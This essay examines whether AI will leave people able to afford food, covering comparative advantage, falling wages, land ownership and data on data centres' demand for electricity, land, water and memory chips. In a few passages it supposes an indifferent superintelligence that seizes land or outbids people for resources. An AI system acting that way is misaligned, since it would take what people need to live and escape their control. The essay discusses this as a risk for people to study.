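Many economists answer fears about AI and jobs with *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
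|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at making both hot dogs and buns. But in the time it takes to make one hot dog, it could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Sylvania therefore gives up less by making hot dogs. If it makes 45 of them and trades 15 for 30 Freedonian buns, both countries get the same food for less work. This would still be true if Freedonia became a thousand times faster at both, because the gain from trade depends on how many buns each country gives up to make a hot dog.

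The principle guarantees that trade leaves Sylvania better off than it would be on its own, but not that Sylvania could survive on its own. The example assumes that the Sylvanians have ovens, wheat and somewhere to live. If they rent their fields and Freedonian data centres outbid them for the land, they have only their labour left to sell.

That labour might be worth very little. Suppose that a person's food costs $5 a day, and that an AI can do the person's whole day of work in six minutes on a computer that rents for $10 an hour. No employer would pay the person more than $1 for the day. At 90 cents, both sides gain, since the employer saves ten cents and the person would otherwise earn nothing, but the person still can't afford enough food and starves. Barnett points out that anyone can find work if they will accept a low enough wage, so having a job doesn't guarantee enough to live on.

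Horses are the usual example. They kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Noah Smith explains in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that horses became too expensive to keep mainly because they needed city land for stables and people to look after them, and both had become more valuable in other uses. Food mattered less because calories were getting cheaper. Yudkowsky adds that Europeans could profit more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading with them, despite comparative advantage, because the land could be worth more than the work of the people living on it.

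Horses couldn't own property, save money or vote for subsidies, so the comparison works well for a person who has only labour to sell but poorly for a landowner in a functioning democracy.

### The case for high wages

Smith accepts all this and still thinks that people could have well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. His argument depends on computing power being limited. In his example, a certain amount of it can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces only $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would give up $1,000, so the human doctor keeps the job. He thinks more computing power would not change this, because a richer society would also have more valuable uses for it. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* similarly argues that people are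 limited by time and AI by computing power, and that these limits are different enough to keep people in work.

In Restrepo's model, too, the value of computing keeps wages above zero. That value settles at a constant level because the economy can always add more computing power, and wages settle with it. Smith instead expects the value to keep rising without limit, and suggests that rich customers might happily pay $300 for a haircut. But if a robot could give an equally good haircut using $20 of computing, few hairdressers could charge $300 unless customers specifically wanted a human.

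The argument works best if something people don't need, such as chip factories, limits the supply of AI. Smith cites Rock's Law, which holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Scarce chips make AI expensive without raising the price of food. If power and land are the limit instead, the scarcity that protects the doctor's job also makes the doctor's food more expensive. Smith acknowledges that AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food, and that "it could make economic sense to starve human beings" to run more AI. He compares this to farms that use most of the Colorado River's water while nearby households run short, and to the cash crops thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. He expects most governments to prevent the worst by taxing AI's owners or limiting the resources AI can use.

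When he republished the essay in 2026, Smith put this concern first. He wrote that the economic danger of AI is really that it will use up the land and energy people need, not that it will take their jobs. He now wants laws that limit data centres, though perhaps not the hard cap proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders. Such limits would keep land and power available to people. They would also keep computing scarce, which in his argument protects wages.

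Other critics of Barnett's forecast object to counting AI as labour. They argue that machines have always counted as capital and that more capital has raised wages for two centuries. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, people to move into managing teams of AIs, and licensed professions such as medicine to change slowly. This is a reasonable account of the next few years, when people would still do the tasks that AI does badly, but it doesn't cover what happens once AI can manage those teams too. Calling robots capital doesn't rule out falling wages, since they are capital in all of Trammell's formulas and wages still fall in the third.

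The critics have a better point about timing. On the way to full automation, people whose work AI can't yet do might earn very high wages and buy land or shares. By the time their wages fell, they might not need the income.

### Income without wages

Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare because people don't have to live on wages. He expects them to live on investments, government benefits and charity. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, similarly describes a future in which wages fall to the price of a machine substitute while people who own capital become very rich.

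In the last row of the wheat table, a tenant who earns $3 a day can't afford food. But if the tenant owned the 0.19 hectares, a solar company would pay up to $8,300 a year for it. The owner could buy a year's wheat for $2,800 and have $5,500 left, or keep the field and eat what it grows. The rise in rents that leaves a tenant without enough food would therefore make an owner better off. Restrepo argues that even if scarce land drove wages down, the economy's total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That protects people only if they own the land, and billions of people own little or none.

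One remedy would be to give everyone a share in advance. The Darden School of Business, describing the paper by Korinek and Stiglitz, mentions giving people permanent rights to use land and energy. If each person had a right to the 1,900 square metres in the example and could not sell it, no rent could price them out of food. A right they could sell would be riskier, because someone in debt might sell it and have nothing left. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns, or paying everyone a universal income. Taxes could also pay for such support. Food for everyone at the highest wheat price in the table would cost about $23 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of today's world output but a small share of an economy hundreds of times larger.

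*Gradual Disempowerment* is less confident that such arrangements would last. It distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which rising prices make necessities unaffordable. Even in the absolute case, entertainment and conversation with AI companions might be almost free, because they require little more than computing.

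The first condition could also lead to the second. Governments now depend on their citizens for work and taxes, which gives even unpleasant governments a reason to keep people fed. A government that raised most of its money from AI companies would have less reason to listen to people who wanted farmland protected, and the companies would have more money to lobby against them. This political prediction does not follow from the wage models, and voters might insist on generous benefits while they still had the power.

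Income from land, shares or benefits depends on others respecting people's property. An indifferent optimizer strong enough to seize a field would pay rent only while renting used fewer resources than seizing it.

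## Market data on AI's demand for power, land and chips

The companies that run AI buy power, land and chips in the same markets as everyone else, although no AI system yet bids for farmland on its own account. Prices in those markets give some early evidence on whether AI can outbid people for things that both need.

### The size of the demand

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is an average of about 55 billion watts. The total includes web hosting, video and storage as well as AI. The IEA puts it at 1.5% of the world's electricity and expects the share to reach about 3% in 2030.

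Data centres use about a fifteenth of the 0.8 trillion watts that human bodies run on, and about 0.3% of all the energy the world consumes.

The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, while the world used 3% more. Enlit World, an energy news site, gives the IEA's figure for AI-focused data centres as 50%. If the 17% rate continued, in about 17 years data centres would draw as much power as all human bodies, though the IEA projects slower growth. Data centres added about 70 terawatt-hours of demand in 2025, while all other uses added more than 800.

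The energy needed for a typical AI task has been falling by a factor of ten or more each year, but total energy use has risen because more people use AI and use it for more demanding tasks.

### Effects on electricity prices

A global share of 1.5% can still cause a local shortage, because a power station in Norway can't supply Virginia. The best-documented case is the grid that a company called PJM runs across 13 eastern and midwestern US states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds *capacity auctions* to pay power station owners for keeping their stations available in a future year. It forecasts peak demand and buys enough capacity to meet it, so the price of capacity can rise years before anyone uses the power.

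PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 the following year (*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, 2026), and the next three auctions all reached a price cap. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much of the cost is due to data centres by calculating what each auction would have cost without them. It attributes to them $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the auction that set the $269.92 price, according to RTO Insider, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of four auctions, or 46%, according to Utility Dive.

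| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt per day | Total cost | Monitor's estimate of data centres' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | Not in the four-auction total |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

The monitor's estimate has fallen each year, but the shortage isn't necessarily easing, because the cap limits how much data centres can add to the price. In the opinion blog post *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, Phillips cites PJM's simulation of the latest auction, which put the cost without a cap at $29.7 billion.

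Data centres that don't exist yet accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion cost in the auction for 2027, according to Utility Dive. If companies cancel some of those projects, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

A household that draws 3 kilowatts when the grid is busiest would have paid about $2.60 a month for capacity at the 2024 price and about $25 at the 2025 price. Bills in New Jersey rose by a similar amount, $22.67 to $28.02 a month, in June 2025. The state's utility board called PJM's capacity prices the main cause, according to The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant*.

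For a data centre, the latest capacity price comes to about 12 cents per watt per year. The B200 chips inside it cost $6 to $8 per watt per year, so capacity adds 2% or less to the cost of the chips. A price rise that a family notices every month would hardly change a company's decision to build. AI's owners also have a lot to spend. Kauf (2026) notes in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, that five technology companies now invest more than the world invests in oil and gas production, mostly in data centres.

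The monitor's figures have weaknesses. PJM (2025) notes that not all customers pay the auction price, because some utilities own power stations or have separate contracts. Phillips adds that the latest estimate was preliminary and that the monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, has argued for a separate auction for data centres, so he isn't neutral about the remedy. But PJM also blames data centres for much of the shortage, which its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes to a surge in their demand combined with supply-chain problems.

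Companies have been slow to build power stations, even though high prices should encourage them to. The July 2026 auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's requirement and attracted only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* says investors are wary because they can't tell how many data centres will be built and because PJM may change its rules.

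### Why another study found lower prices

Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that rising demand had tended to reduce electricity prices (*Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, 2025). They compared 48 states between 2019 and 2024, controlling for gas prices, rooftop solar and other influences. A 10% increase in a state's electricity sales was associated with a fall of about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in its average price, after inflation.

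Both findings can be right, because a grid's costs are partly fixed. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on power stations and wires and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, at 10 cents each. If a data centre buys another billion and the existing equipment can supply it, the price falls to 9.1 cents. If the utility must spend another $300 million a year on new equipment, the price rises to 11.8 cents. Many states had spare capacity during the years that Wiser and colleagues studied, while PJM is now short of it.

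Wiser and colleagues' data end in 2024, before PJM's first expensive auction price took effect in June 2025. They also measured the effect of all new demand on the average price for all customers, while the monitor looked at data centres' effect on one part of the bill. When they examined households alone, the benefit was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They explain that businesses accounted for most of the growth and that utilities have tended to divide costs in large customers' favour.

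The lead author's later presentation, *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser, 2025), concluded that the effect of data centres on prices "could go either way". People can also pay for distant data centres. Maryland has few, but its consumer advocate says PJM's rules assign the state's customers $2 billion of the cost of power lines for data centres elsewhere.

### Land and water

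Data centres take up little land. Meta's data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, was initially planned to draw more than 2 billion watts on 2,250 acres of former farmland, or about 220 watts per square metre. At that density, all the world's data centres would fit into about 250 square kilometres. Solar farms to power them would cover about 5,500 square kilometres, equal to less than 0.04% of the world's cropland.

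In a few places, however, AI companies already pay far more for land than any farmer could. In late 2025 Amazon bought about 190 acres in northern Virginia from the housebuilder Stanley Martin for $700 million. That is around $3.6 million an acre, or about 600 times the average price of American cropland. Amazon was paying mostly for permission to build and for nearby power lines and fibre-optic cables, so the sale is a poor guide to the price of ordinary farmland. But people hoping to buy a house nearby may still lose out.

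Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, mostly for cooling. American farms take that much for irrigation in about three and a half hours. Generating the data centres' electricity consumed about 12 times as much water as they consumed directly.

A single site can still matter to a town with one small river or aquifer. *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* in The New Republic (2026) reports that in November 2026 one Kansas community banned for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. A site at that limit would use about as much water in a year as 75 acres of irrigated crops. Operators' water use is sometimes unclear. *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* in The National Law Review (2026) reports that in September the governor ordered officials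 to enforce the state's water reporting rules against data centres and to audit how much water they take.

### Memory chips

AI processors need *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. It takes about three times as much silicon wafer per bit as ordinary computer memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's supply of both kinds, so when they move production to AI memory, they make less for phones and laptops.

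Samsung raised the contract price of a 32-gigabyte memory module from $149 in September 2025 to $239 in November. In December, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply larger customers. The same month, Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, raised the price of one model from $120 to $145 and blamed the cost of memory.

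The memory chip shortage is a clear case of AI outbidding ordinary buyers, but it is the least dangerous kind. People don't need memory chips to stay alive. Manufacturers are short of factories rather than silicon, so they can end the shortage by building more, though this takes years. Scarce chips also limit how many AI systems can compete for land and power.

### Voters and regulators

The dispute over PJM is mainly about who should pay. The federal energy regulator suspended PJM's plan to buy emergency capacity in September 2026, partly because the plan might charge households for data centres' growth. The US Department of Energy then argued that data centres and other large users must pay for the new supply they need, as Howland reported in *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (2026). The department cited the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, companies' voluntary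 promise to protect consumers from such costs.

In November, state consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction, according to Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026). The monitor warned that data centre forecasts could add $5 billion to $10 billion to the auction's cost. PJM's board refused, arguing that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable and that the cap would protect customers, as Phillips recounts in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*.

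On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking to join the state's grid, as Cobler reported in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (2026). The grid operator stopped approving connections for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. In September, Abbott also halted environmental permits. Officials resumed issuing permits in mid-November, but there was no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

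The Texas queue also shows that companies may request far more power than they will use. In August it held more than 1,800 projects, mostly data centres, with requests totalling over 474 billion watts. That is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met, and more than eight times the average power used by all the world's data centres in 2025. Only 66 billion watts were in the grid operator's top tier, and the head of the state's utility commission said much of the rest would never arrive. Companies drop projects that won't earn enough from customers, but an indifferent optimizer would not have that limit.

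By 13 November, Americans had voted on 47 local and state ballot measures on data centres in 2026, and 46 of the results limited development, according to McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Ohio voters approved 21 of the local restrictions, and campaigners there are now collecting signatures for a statewide ban on sites that use more than 25 megawatts, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). In Texas, Abbott lost the governorship to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium until legislators pass stronger protections, according to Foxhall's *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (2026).

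These votes are some evidence against the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments would stop listening to people as AI companies grew richer, although those companies also spent millions on Ohio's elections. The votes are weak evidence about a superintelligence, which might not depend on people as Amazon does. A council can refuse Amazon a permit because Amazon needs courts to enforce its contracts, workers to build its sites and customers to pay for them.
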